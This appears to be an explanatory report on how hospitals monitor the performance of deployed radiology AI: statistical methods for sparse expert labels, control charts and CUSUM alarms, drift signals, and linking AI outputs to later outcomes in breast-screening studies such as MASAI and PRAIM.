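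The gain for sensitivity is smaller. The hospital estimates the share of all scans that have disease and were flagged by the AI, then divides it by the share that have disease. In the example, the margin of error shrinks from about ten percentage points to seven, roughly what doubling the number of expert readings would achieve. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from patients whose disease both the AI and the report missed, and the reports contain no information about them.

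If the hospital has already reviewed all the disagreements, experts would need to read about 1,400 of the 9,030 scans that both the AI and the report called negative to bring the margin down to five points. At 30 scans a week, this would take about 47 weeks. Two readers each spending 3.5 minutes per scan would need a combined three and a half hours a week. That workload is manageable, but the review would be far too slow to catch a sudden fault, so the hospital would still need to compare the AI with reports daily.

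*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating in advance how many expert labels a study needs. If the cheap labels carry no information, the formulas give the same sample size as for a study that uses expert labels alone.

In recent medical tests, these methods reduced the number of expert labels needed, though by uneven amounts. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed a version for monitoring health AI that can combine several predictors and sends experts more of the cases on which the predictions are unreliable. On simulated data and three health tasks, none of them imaging, its confidence intervals were 10% to 40% narrower than those from a similar method with one predictor when budgets were small. Narrowing an interval by 40% would otherwise take nearly three times as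 many labels, and narrowing it by 10% would take about a quarter more. Brawand and colleagues warn that changes in patients or software can make the rule for choosing cases out of date. The estimate then becomes less precise, but it stays unbiased if every scan has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) used chest X-rays to compare how common an enlarged heart was in patients over and under 40. Their method selected which X-rays to label, and its estimate was as precise as one based on nearly three times as many randomly selected X-rays. The "expert" labels were the existing labels in the CheXpert dataset, so the test shows that the statistical method works but not what real experts would have found.

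*Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) had less success using another chest X-ray dataset to estimate how the chance of fluid around the lung changes with age. Standard prediction-powered inference did poorly because the AI's predictions were on the wrong scale for that question. A refined version needed about 5% fewer labels than an existing method that tunes λ. None of these three papers measured the sensitivity of an imaging product in use at a hospital, so a hospital should first try the method on scans that experts have already labelled.

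### Other models and input data

Radiology reports and expert review are two of the four monitoring strategies in a diagram from *Technological Innovation & Considerations for Post Market Performance Monitoring in Radiology* (Kottler, 2024), a set of slides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website. The slides are about generative AI, but the strategies also suit software that detects disease.

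| Strategy | What the AI is compared with | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated monitoring** | The radiology report | Continuous and easy to scale up | Built-in error rate, slow results where cases are few |
| **Expert in the loop** | A consensus of radiologists | Accurate, can reveal automation bias | Intermittent and expensive |
| **Ensemble monitoring** | Other AI models | Easy to scale up, needs no report | May miss drift unless the models are retrained, technically difficult |
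| **Input data monitoring** | The data used to train the AI | Easy to scale up, can warn the user | May not track accuracy, needs access to the training data |

A separate table in the slides adds stress tests on known cases and feedback from users. The slides are Kottler's own and don't state the FDA's position. Kottler is a part-owner of Radiology Partners, which has a minority stake in Aidoc.

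One of Kottler's examples combines the first two strategies. An LLM compared AI-written impressions with the signed versions in 3,000 randomly selected reports, and a panel of radiologists judged the results. The panel found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the AI's impressions and in 1.0% of those that radiologists had edited. A comparison that treated the signed text as correct could have missed the errors in that 1.0%.

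Scores from other models can also make performance estimates based on a few expert labels more accurate. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined several models' scores on 1,000 unlabelled cases with 20 to 100 labelled ones. The resulting estimates of the models' performance had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the labelled cases alone. The tests included hospital records but no images, and the method needs numerical scores, which some imaging products don't provide.

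A hospital with one haemorrhage detector could use a second model in a simpler way, to search the scans that were negative according to both the detector and the report. Experts could read every scan the second model flagged and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results to account for the sampling. The random sample is still necessary because a haemorrhage too faint for the first detector and the radiologist may also be too faint for the second model.

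## How is a fall in performance detected from a stream of comparisons?

Agreement between AI outputs and reports varies from week to week even when nothing has changed. A hospital that compares them every day therefore needs a rule for deciding when a drop in agreement probably reflects a real change rather than chance. Making any such rule more sensitive detects real falls sooner but causes more false alarms.

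### What to measure, and against what baseline

Overall agreement between the AI and the reports barely changes when the AI starts to miss a rare finding. It is better to track the AI's apparent sensitivity, which is the share of scans with the finding in the report that the AI also flags, and, separately, the share of AI alerts that the reports confirm.

The Royal College of Radiologists accepts that a hospital looking only for change may not need experts to settle every disagreement, provided it uses the same method throughout. Its example of a trigger is a rise in disagreement on pneumothorax from 3% to 8% over two audits. Whether such a rise reflects a real change depends partly on the size of the audits. With 100 X-rays in each, disagreements rise from 3 to 8, which could easily be chance, while with 400 in each they rise from 12 to 32, which is probably real.

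The baseline should come from a period when the software was known to work, because if the software was faulty from the first day, the baseline will include the fault. The baseline also needs enough cases. With 100 report-positive scans, a true rate of 92% could easily be measured as 95%, and the hospital would then set its alarm limit too high.

A fixed baseline is better than a moving one for detecting a slow decline. If agreement falls by one point a month and the hospital compares each month with the one before, no month looks unusual, even though agreement falls by 12 points over a year.

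A short time window detects changes quickly but gives noisy results, while a long one can hide a problem. Cook and colleagues show that at the Mayo Clinic, the monthly failure rate of the program that outlines head and neck arteries rose through much of 2024, while its running average stayed below 5%.

### The same fall at a large and a small hospital

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends control charts, a tool from factory quality control. These charts plot a measure over time, with limits that mark its normal range. A point outside the limits sets off an alarm.

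Suppose baseline agreement on report-positive scans is 92%, and the hospital has 40 such scans a week. The standard error of the weekly figure is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 40), or 4.3 percentage points. A common limit is three standard errors below the baseline, here 79.1%, so nine or more disagreements in a week raise an alarm.

If agreement then falls to 80%, the hospital should expect an average of eight disagreements a week, one fewer than the nine needed to trigger an alarm. The chance of nine or more is about 41% each week, so the average wait for an alarm is about 2.5 weeks.

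At a smaller hospital with 10 report-positive scans a week, the standard error is 8.6 points and the limit is 66%, so it takes at least four disagreements in a week to trigger an alarm. After the same fall, the average is two a week. The chance of an alarm is only 12% each week, and the average wait for one is about eight weeks.

The smaller hospital could raise the alarm at three disagreements instead. That would cut the wait to three weeks but cause about two false alarms a year. This may be worthwhile, since checking an alarm means rereading a handful of scans. Pooling the results into four-week blocks doesn't shorten the wait, because even though the chance of an alarm rises to 41% per block, the average wait is nearly ten weeks.

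Even a large hospital sees few cases of a rare finding. At a prevalence of 2%, it takes 500 scans to produce 10 positive reports. Subgroups have the same problem. If a tenth of the 40 weekly positives are in patients over 80, the hospital has only four, and the three-standard-error rule becomes unreliable. Two disagreements in a week are enough to trigger an alarm, which happens by chance about every 29 weeks. A hospital watching ten subgroups of that size would get a false alarm roughly every three weeks. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* lists both scarce labels and finding the affected subgroup as open problems.

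Small hospitals can pool their results if they use the same software. This works well for detecting a bad software update, which affects all of them, but poorly for detecting a fault at one hospital. If agreement falls to 80% at one of four equally large hospitals, the pooled figure drops only from 92% to 89%.

### Adding up small shortfalls

The weekly chart forgets each week as soon as the next begins. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the shortfall forward, so several mildly bad weeks can add up to an alarm. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, give the formula, which for a falling measure is:

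> New total = max(0, old total + baseline − allowance − latest result)

The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up, and the hospital raises an alarm when the total passes a chosen limit.

The smaller hospital could apply this to its weekly count of disagreements, which averages 0.8 at baseline and 2 after the fall. Each week it adds that week's count to a running total and subtracts 1.5, without letting the total go below zero, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches 3. If the counts for five weeks are 2, 1, 3, 2 and 3, the total is 0.5, 0, 1.5, 2 and 3.5, and the alarm comes in the fifth week. The weekly chart would not have raised an alarm, because no single week reached four disagreements.

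| Method | Average wait after a fall from 92% to 80% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 40 scans a week, alarm at 9 disagreements | 2.5 weeks | 5 years |
| 10 scans a week, alarm at 4 | 8 weeks | 3 years |
| 10 scans a week, alarm at 3 | 3 weeks | 6 months |
| 10 scans a week, CUSUM | 6 weeks | 4 years |

The CUSUM detects a fall faster than the usual weekly limit and gives fewer false alarms. Its advantage is greater when the fall is small compared with the normal variation. Prathapan and colleagues, led by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), simulated a performance measure that fell from 0.86 to 0.83 and had a daily standard deviation of 0.05. The CUSUM took 26.5 days on average to detect the fall, with 404 days between false alarms. A chart with limits at three standard deviations would take about 120 days, with a false alarm about every 370 days.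 Raising the CUSUM's limit increased the time between false alarms to 1,251 days but delayed detection by 11 days.

The same team ran a mammography model on 100 cancer-free exams a day and then applied a noise filter to the images. Specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%, and the CUSUM detected this in three to four days. The team monitored specificity because the screening data contained too few cancers to monitor sensitivity. A rise in specificity isn't necessarily an improvement, since software that flags fewer scans may miss more cancers.

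*AIM-CU*, a downloadable tool, calculates the settings from the false-alarm rate a hospital will accept, and estimates in advance how long a fall of a given size would go unnoticed. It can't shorten that delay much for a hospital with very few positive scans.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

An alarm means that the AI and the reports agree less than they did. It doesn't identify which of them changed, or whether something between them broke. Feng and colleagues suggest a cause-and-effect diagram, which lists possible causes by category so that staff can work through them. For imaging AI, the list might look like this:

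| Possible cause | What points to it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Broken routing** | Outputs are missing, perhaps for one type of scan | Compare eligible scans with completed runs |
| **Labelling LLM** | Several AI products that share the labeller get worse on the same day | Read the disputed reports, and rerun the old labeller |
| **Radiologists' wording** | The change starts with a new template or involves a few radiologists | Label a fresh sample of reports by hand |
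| **Scanner** | Disagreements cluster on one machine or protocol | Split the results by scanner and software version |
| **Patient mix** | Agreement is steady within each group, but difficult cases are more common | Compare like with like |
| **Imaging AI** | The change affects all scanners from the date of an update | Run both versions on the same scans |

It makes sense to check routing and the labeller first, because staff can do that without rereading any images. Experts then need to look at the disputed scans.

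A change in patient mix is easy to mistake for a software fault. At Emory, the haemorrhage detector found 96% of large haemorrhages and 75% of small ones. If small haemorrhages rose from a fifth to half of the total, its overall sensitivity would fall from 92% to 86% with no change in the software. The hospital might still want to act, because the detector would be missing a larger share of its patients' haemorrhages.

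A scanner software upgrade can have a much larger effect. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography system tripled the AI's recall rate, to nearly 50% of women. A new threshold brought the rate back to normal.

An update to the AI is the easiest cause to test, provided the hospital can still run the old version. *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* (Carey) describes such a test at a Cleveland hospital in 2025, on software that scores calcium in the heart's arteries. Radiologists had noticed a shift after an update, so the team ran both versions on the scans of 110 patients. In patients without stents, the average score was 452.7 with the old version and 288.5 with the new one. Eighteen patients moved from the moderate category to the minimal one. However, the new version was better at detecting stents,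 finding eight of ten when the old one had found none.

The comparison shows that the update changed the scores. The evidence that the new scores were worse is weaker, since it rests on the radiologists' preference for the old version in most cases. The hospital did not automatically return to the old version and was still discussing this with the supplier.

### What the Mayo Clinic's monitoring found

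Cook and colleagues give the fullest account of monitoring in daily practice, from the Mayo Clinic, where 17 in-house algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. Systematic monitoring began there in spring 2024. IT staff get daily automatic emails about crashes and high memory use. Staff review dashboards and control charts weekly, and each algorithm has an annual review that includes feedback from its users.

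Radiologists check the results of four algorithms in a viewer called ROCKET. "Accept" sends the result to the PACS, "rework" sends it to imaging specialists for correction, and "reject" is mostly for scans too noisy to measure. The weekly charts track these clicks and the number of runs, with limits based on counts from before the current calendar year. The team also gets an alert when an unfamiliar scanner model appears or a scan setting is outside the previous range.

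Two algorithms' weekly run counts dropped to zero. One was the nerve-tract program that stopped receiving scans when staff renamed an MRI series. A weekly email and the control chart both showed the drop, and the MRI technologists explained it. IT staff then ran the program on request until they fixed the routing rules. The other algorithm, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped receiving scans because the hospital's technical architecture had changed, although the scans still had the right names. Another model was already doing the same job elsewhere in the clinic, so the team retired this one.

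A third chart showed a surge in ROCKET clicks for an algorithm that measures body composition. The surge came from one new user, who wanted the kidney stone software's results and had clicked on the body composition results by mistake. Clicks can put results into the patient's record, so the team explained this to the user and improved its training material. One person's misunderstanding could also shift the acceptance rate, so clicks may be misleading as a measure of accuracy.

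The failures on photon-counting CT scans took longer to explain because staff reported them one at a time and each looked unique. The cause, large images and thin slices, became clear only in the 2024 annual review, when many cases were compared. Failed runs often took more than an hour, longer than specialists needed to draw the outlines by hand. The team changed the routing rules to exclude such scans while it developed a new model.

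Nearly all of these were technical failures in which the algorithm produced nothing, and one was a human mistake. None of the published examples involves an algorithm that ran normally while its results got worse, and run counts could not reveal such a decline. Comparing the results with radiology reports might reveal it. For example, if the kidney stone software began to miss stones that radiologists described, agreement would fall while the run count stayed the same.

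Reports would be less useful for most of the other algorithms, which outline organs or process images and don't return findings that could be checked against a report. For three of them, the clinic keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected, which are a better reference than reports. A dictation macro also inserts some measurements into the report, so agreement on those would be little evidence of accuracy.

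### Signals that need no report

A hospital can also look for changes in the AI's outputs without comparing them with radiologists' reports. *New Epochs in AI Supervision* (Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposed two such signals. Temporal stability compares the AI's current outputs with its own earlier ones. Predictive divergence compares them with the outputs of other AI products that do the same task.

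Both use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are by comparing each with their average. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If software flags 10% of X-rays one month and 30% the next, the divergence between the two months is about 0.05.

The team tested the signals on 3,993 chest X-rays from one clinic, using three commercial products that look for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). From month to month, each product's outputs diverged from its own recent outputs by less than 0.2. In June 2020, after Covid-19 arrived, the divergence jumped to between 0.44 and 0.51 for all three.

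The signals changed clearly during the pandemic, but they could not show whether any product had become less accurate. Divergence between the first and second products rose from 0.12 to 0.27, while divergence between the first and third fell from 0.55 to 0.17. The team's explanation for the fall is that the third product had always flagged too many X-rays, and during the pandemic more patients really did have consolidation, so the two products agreed more often.

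The alarm limit was also unclear. In the paper, a divergence of 0.105 counts as outside the 20% tolerance for one signal, but 0.116 counts as inside it for the other. All four authors worked for CARPL.ai, which sells a platform for running radiology AI.

*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) builds these signals into a fuller framework that also measures how uncertain the AI is, to help staff decide which scans to review first. Alarms lead to escalating responses and a search for the cause. In one illustration, a scanner gets a software update in week 6 and the divergence crosses its limit in week 7. Staff pause the AI for that scanner in week 8, correct how the images are prepared, and see normal values again by week 10. This is a sensible use of the signal because staff treat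 the alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the AI has become less accurate.

Monitoring the AI's outputs alone is attractive mainly because it is fast. Every scan produces an output, whereas only a few produce a positive report, and there is no need to wait for the radiologist. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applied a CUSUM to the share of mammograms that an AI classified as negative. The CUSUM detected a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in about five days, with 293 days between false alarms.

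Hospitals can monitor the images as well. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, simulated a stream of 100 CT images a day in which the share taken from the wrong angle rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. A CUSUM detected the change within two days. A three-standard-deviation chart raised a single alarm, a week after the change, and then returned to normal. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, found that performance alone is a poor guide to whether the images have changed, which is a reason to monitor both. They also found that detection depends heavily on sample size, so having few cases remains a problem for small hospitals even if they monitor the images.

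An AI's alert rate can stay the same while its performance gets much worse. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 scans every month, but correct alerts fall from 80 to 60 and false alerts rise from 20 to 40. Comparing its results with a second model's might reveal the drop, unless both models make the same mistakes.

In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models at Stanford to check an FDA-cleared haemorrhage detector on 2,919 head CTs. The detector was wrong on 592 scans, and all five models agreed with it on 138 of those. Its errors included 60 missed haemorrhages, and all five models agreed with it on 21 of them, mostly very subtle bleeds. The models are a useful check on the other errors, but a hospital that relied on them alone would have had no warning of about a third of the missed haemorrhages.

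The most recent test combined several of these signals. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two chest X-ray products on stored images at two NHS trusts. Their CUSUM allowed for patient mix by comparing each output with the result expected for a patient of that age and sex. At the first trust, it raised three alarms for one product and one for the other. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm and the team ran many charts, so some of the four alarms may be false.

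The team also tracked how often readers accepted the AI's results. At the second trust, the fitted rate rose from about 71% to 83% over ten sessions. Without a reference standard, Luis and colleagues could not determine whether the readers had learned when to trust the AI or had stopped checking it. Several team members work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform, but they disclose this limit and a more basic failure. The platform kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the second trust's output and image data were gone before the team extracted them. A hospital investigating a slow decline would need records that go back to the baseline.

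## How can AI results be linked to what later happened to the patient?

A radiology report and an expert rereading are both opinions about an image. A biopsy, an operation or a later scan provides new evidence, and can reveal disease that everyone who read the first scan missed. A hospital that links such evidence to its AI outputs can try to answer three questions, each of which needs different data:

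| Question | Data needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Was the finding there?** | The AI output and a later test | A biopsy shows that the spot the AI marked was cancer |
| **Did the AI change what clinicians did?** | The decision before and after the AI output, or a comparison group without AI | A radiologist recalls a woman only after an alert |
| **Did patients fare better?** | Health outcomes of similar patients with and without AI | Fewer women die of breast cancer |

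Whether the AI was right, whether it changed the patient's care and whether the patient benefited can have different answers for the same patient. If the AI flags a haemorrhage that the radiologist has already seen, it is right but does not change the patient's care. If an AI finding leads to surgery for a cancer that would never have caused symptoms, the AI is right and changes the patient's care, but the patient is worse off.

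### What later evidence exists

| Use of AI | Later evidence | Usual delay | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breast screening** | Biopsy, surgical pathology, cancer registry | Weeks for a biopsy, two to three years for cancers that screening missed | Women who are not recalled rarely have a biopsy |
| **Lung nodules** | Repeat CT, biopsy, cancer registry | Months to several years | Most small nodules never need a biopsy, and some patients miss their repeat scans |
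| **Brain haemorrhage** | Repeat CT or MRI, operation notes, discharge diagnosis | Hours to days, sometimes weeks for coded diagnoses | Few patients with a normal scan have another, and a new bleed can start after the first |
| **Fractures** | Repeat X-ray, CT or MRI, clinic or operation notes | Days to weeks | Small missed fractures may heal without another visit |

The discharge diagnosis is the easiest outcome to obtain because hospitals already code it for billing or statistics. It is also one of the weakest checks on the AI result, since the doctor who writes it has usually read the radiology report. If the radiologist missed a small haemorrhage, the discharge diagnosis will probably omit it too. Operation notes are more independent because the surgeon sees the bleed directly, but most patients with a small haemorrhage never have an operation.

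### How breast screening audits its radiologists

Breast screening services were comparing radiologists' decisions with later diagnoses long before they used modern AI. FDA mammography rules require each US facility to follow up positive mammograms and compare the pathology results with the radiologist's report. The facility must analyse these results for each radiologist and for all of them together. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005) describes annual inspections that check, among other things, whether a facility has such a system.

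Screening audits commonly use these measures:

- The recall rate is the share of screened women whom the service calls back for more tests.
- The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found through screening per 1,000 women screened.
- The positive predictive value of recall is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer.
- The positive predictive value of biopsy is the share of biopsies that find cancer.
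- The interval cancer rate is the number of cancers per 1,000 women that come to light after a negative screen and before the next one is due.
- Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers.

Small differences in how a measure is defined can change the result. *Mammography*, a teaching handout by Covington, distinguishes between the share of biopsy recommendations that lead to a cancer diagnosis and the share of completed biopsies that do. If radiologists recommend 100 biopsies, 90 women have one and 36 of them have cancer, the first figure is 36% and the second is 40%. The follow-up period also has to be fixed. Covington counts cancers diagnosed within a year, and so do the amended US rules, according to *What data are facilities responsible for collecting and reviewing?*, a help page from the software supplier I-O Trak.

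Interval cancers are the hardest to count because a woman may go to a different hospital when she finds a lump. *Incidence and Risk Factors of Interval and Screen-Detected Breast Cancer* identified them by combining the Swedish Cancer Register with women's individual screening histories. They made up about 30% of the breast cancers in screened women, so an audit that counted only cancers found at screening would miss a large share of cases.

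Some interval cancers grow quickly after a normal mammogram, so not every one is a mistake. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) went back to the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer. Two radiologists classified each mammogram as a true negative, as having minimal signs or as a false negative, meaning a cancer that the readers should have caught. They also checked whether the AI had marked the right place.

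*AI-based prevention of interval cancers in a national mammography screening program*, a larger review by Byng and colleagues, covered 2,396 interval cancers. Of these, 374 (16%) were false negatives and 468 (20%) had minimal signs, according to a summary on the website of the AI company Vara. A hospital that counted every interval cancer as an AI error would therefore blame the software for many cancers that nobody could have seen.

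### What the MASAI trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national screening programme. After each mammogram, the PACS randomly assigned the woman to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms in the top category, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but were instructed to turn on the AI's marks only after reading the images themselves.

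The trial team checked the medical records and pathology reports of every recalled woman and linked the trial to the regional cancer registry. To count interval cancers, it planned to follow every woman for at least two years, then allow six months for the registry to record all the cases. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the interval cancer results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, almost five years after the first woman entered the trial.

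| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Recall rate** | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| **Positive predictive value of recall** | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| **Interval cancers** | About 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | About 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

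Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI and raised only seven more false alarms, while the number of readings fell by 44%. Because the trial was randomised, the AI-supported procedure is the most likely reason for the difference. The AI group's results include 342 mammograms that the software failed to analyse, so they reflect how the whole system worked in practice.

The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more and did so, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that the reduction was not significant, yet treats the results as confirming AI's future role in screening. That conclusion seems reasonable for finding cancers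 and saving reading time, but premature for preventing interval cancers.

The increase in sensitivity came mainly from the extra cancers found at screening, not from the fall in interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78% (338 / 431).

By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although randomisation should have given both groups a similar number of women with the disease. Some of the 65 extra cancers would probably have been found without AI at the next screening or later. Others might never have caused symptoms, and some of the difference may be due to chance. If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the other group at the next screening round.

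The types and sizes of the cancers give some reassurance. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the least likely to become dangerous. Gommers and colleagues counted 38 interval cancers larger than 20 millimetres in the AI group and 48 in the other group. However, neither paper measured deaths from breast cancer.

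A single hospital could not repeat this comparison. A service that screens 20,000 women a year would expect about 35 interval cancers. A 12% reduction would mean about four fewer, but chance alone could easily move the number up or down by 12. A new trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size.

### What the PRAIM study found

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of AI use among 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in Germany between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara's software tagged mammograms that looked clearly normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software's "safety net" displayed an alert showing the suspicious area, and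 the radiologist could change the decision.

The study was not randomised. For each mammogram, radiologists chose whether to use the viewer with AI or their usual one. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the AI viewer. During the study, the team learned that some radiologists used the AI viewer to read mammograms tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult cases.

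The team therefore changed its analysis. It gave the most weight to mammograms that could plausibly have ended up in either group, given who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. This changed the results considerably:

| | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found per 1,000** | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
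| **Recalls per 1,000** | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| **Positive predictive value of recall** | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

In the raw figures, the AI group had more recalls, and a smaller share of them led to a cancer diagnosis. After adjustment, both comparisons reversed. The adjusted detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

The adjustment was necessary, and several other methods of adjusting gave similar results. Eisemann and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the AI replaced by a placebo, which should have no effect. The estimated effect was close to zero (0.8%), but its confidence interval reached almost 12%, so moderate bias may remain. Some of the team worked for Vara. The finding is more believable because the randomised MASAI trial also found more cancers with AI.

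PRAIM gives unusually direct evidence of whether AI changed decisions, because the software logged what happened after each alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. A second radiologist read every mammogram and might have caught some of these cancers anyway, so Eisemann and colleagues' claim that they would otherwise have been missed is probably too strong.

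Eisemann and colleagues took the outcomes from the screening programme's standard records, at least 200 days after each woman's mammogram. That is long enough to confirm most cancers found through recall but too short to count interval cancers, which they left for a follow-up after two to three years. The follow-up is important because the adjusted rate of in situ cancers was 1.4 per 1,000 with AI and 0.8 without, and it isn't yet clear how many of the extra cancers would have become invasive.

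### Products that track screening measures

AI companies have begun to sell this kind of tracking. Imaging Technology News' *Lunit Introduces AI Monitoring to Aid Breast Imaging Programs* (2026) describes a November 2026 product for sites that use Lunit's breast software. The product uses a site's own data to show trends in the AI's performance and in the site's screening measures. Lunit presents it as a way to oversee the AI without commissioning a study or buying another company's monitoring tool.

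This could save a hospital a lot of work, but Lunit would supply both the AI and the means of judging it. A hospital would need independent evidence that the product detects real faults before relying on it.

A trend also cannot show that the AI caused an improvement. Lunit compared one customer's screening results from before it adopted AI (2018–19) and after (2023–24). The recall rate fell from 2.8% to 2.5%, and the positive predictive value of recall rose from 16.9% to 22.1%. More than four years separate the two periods, with a pandemic in between, so staff, equipment and patients may all have changed.

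Lunit's false-positive rates, 89.6% before AI and 78.0% after it, are also inconsistent. If the rate means the share of recalls that found no cancer, the 78.0% fits a positive predictive value of 22.1%, but the 89.6% should be about 83%.

### What a hospital has to store and link

The accession number links an AI output to its report, but the patient's next scan will have a different one. To follow patients over time, a hospital needs an identifier that stays the same across visits, departments and ideally hospitals. Sweden gives each resident a personal number that is used across health registers. Where no such number exists, staff may have to match names and dates of birth, which causes missed and false links.

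Links to other hospitals' records matter most for finding the AI's errors. Suppose the software flags 90 haemorrhages and misses 20, and the radiologists miss the same 20. If half of those 20 patients go to another hospital when they get worse, the first hospital will learn of only ten misses without such a link. It will calculate a sensitivity of 90%, although the true figure is 82%.

Registries also have gaps. Socialstyrelsen, Sweden's national board of health and welfare, rates its cancer register as high in quality but less complete for advanced tumours with a poor outlook, especially in older patients. If the AI also missed some of these unregistered cancers, it will look more accurate than it is. Death certificates can help find the missing cases.

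The hospital should also decide in advance how long to wait for an outcome. If a patient has a normal CT, then falls again ten days later and has a haemorrhage, the new bleed is not evidence that the first scan missed one. The hospital would still count it as a miss if it used a 30-day window rather than a 24-hour one. If it chose the window after seeing the results, it could pick the more favourable figure, perhaps without meaning to.

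Longer follow-up usually lowers measured sensitivity because it adds cancers that were too small to see at screening or had not yet developed. In the historical part of their mammography study, Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months and found a sensitivity of 54.1% for the AI and 43.7% for the first human reader. In MASAI, two readers without AI had a sensitivity of 73.8% over about two years. The studies differ in other ways, so follow-up length may not explain the whole gap.

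Another problem with waiting is that outcome data can describe a machine, threshold or software version that the hospital no longer uses. In PRAIM, the AI models changed three times during the study. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* selected 50,000 women screened in 2016, so that three years of follow-up would end before Covid-19 disrupted services. Kelly and colleagues' thresholds, set mostly on data from 2016, led to far too many women being recalled in 2023.

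Finally, the hospital has to keep every AI output, including the negatives, until the outcomes arrive. PRAIM's software analysed all the mammograms, even those that radiologists read without it, so the team could count the cancers on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. There were 45, or 1.6% of the 2,881 cancers. The team could not have calculated this if the system had stored only alerts. A platform that deletes its data after 30 days, as FAMOS did, cannot be used to link AI results to later outcomes.

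If the outputs are gone, a hospital can run the software again on stored images. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* took this approach with mammograms from 2010 to 2018. The researchers identified 1,275 breast cancers in the Cancer Registry of Norway and matched each with ten negative examinations. This design saves computing time, but one examination in 11 showed or preceded a cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, so a positive predictive value calculated directly from the sample would be much too high. A rerun also tests the hospital's current version of the software, which may differ from the one its radiologists used.

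### How outcomes can mislead

Pathology is the strongest evidence of cancer, but only women with suspected cancer get a biopsy. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), describe a breast screening service in Birmingham that ran AI silently for eight months. The human readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had cancer. The AI could not recall anyone, so a woman whom only the AI flagged would not have had a biopsy, and nobody could have known at the time whether the AI was right.

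Doctors do not biopsy random healthy women, so weighting doesn't solve this problem as it does for a random sample of expert readings. The usual substitute is to wait and see who develops cancer. PRAIM has this problem with the 1,156 safety-net alerts that radiologists rejected. Some of the women with rejected alerts may later be found to have interval cancers, which would suggest that the AI was right.

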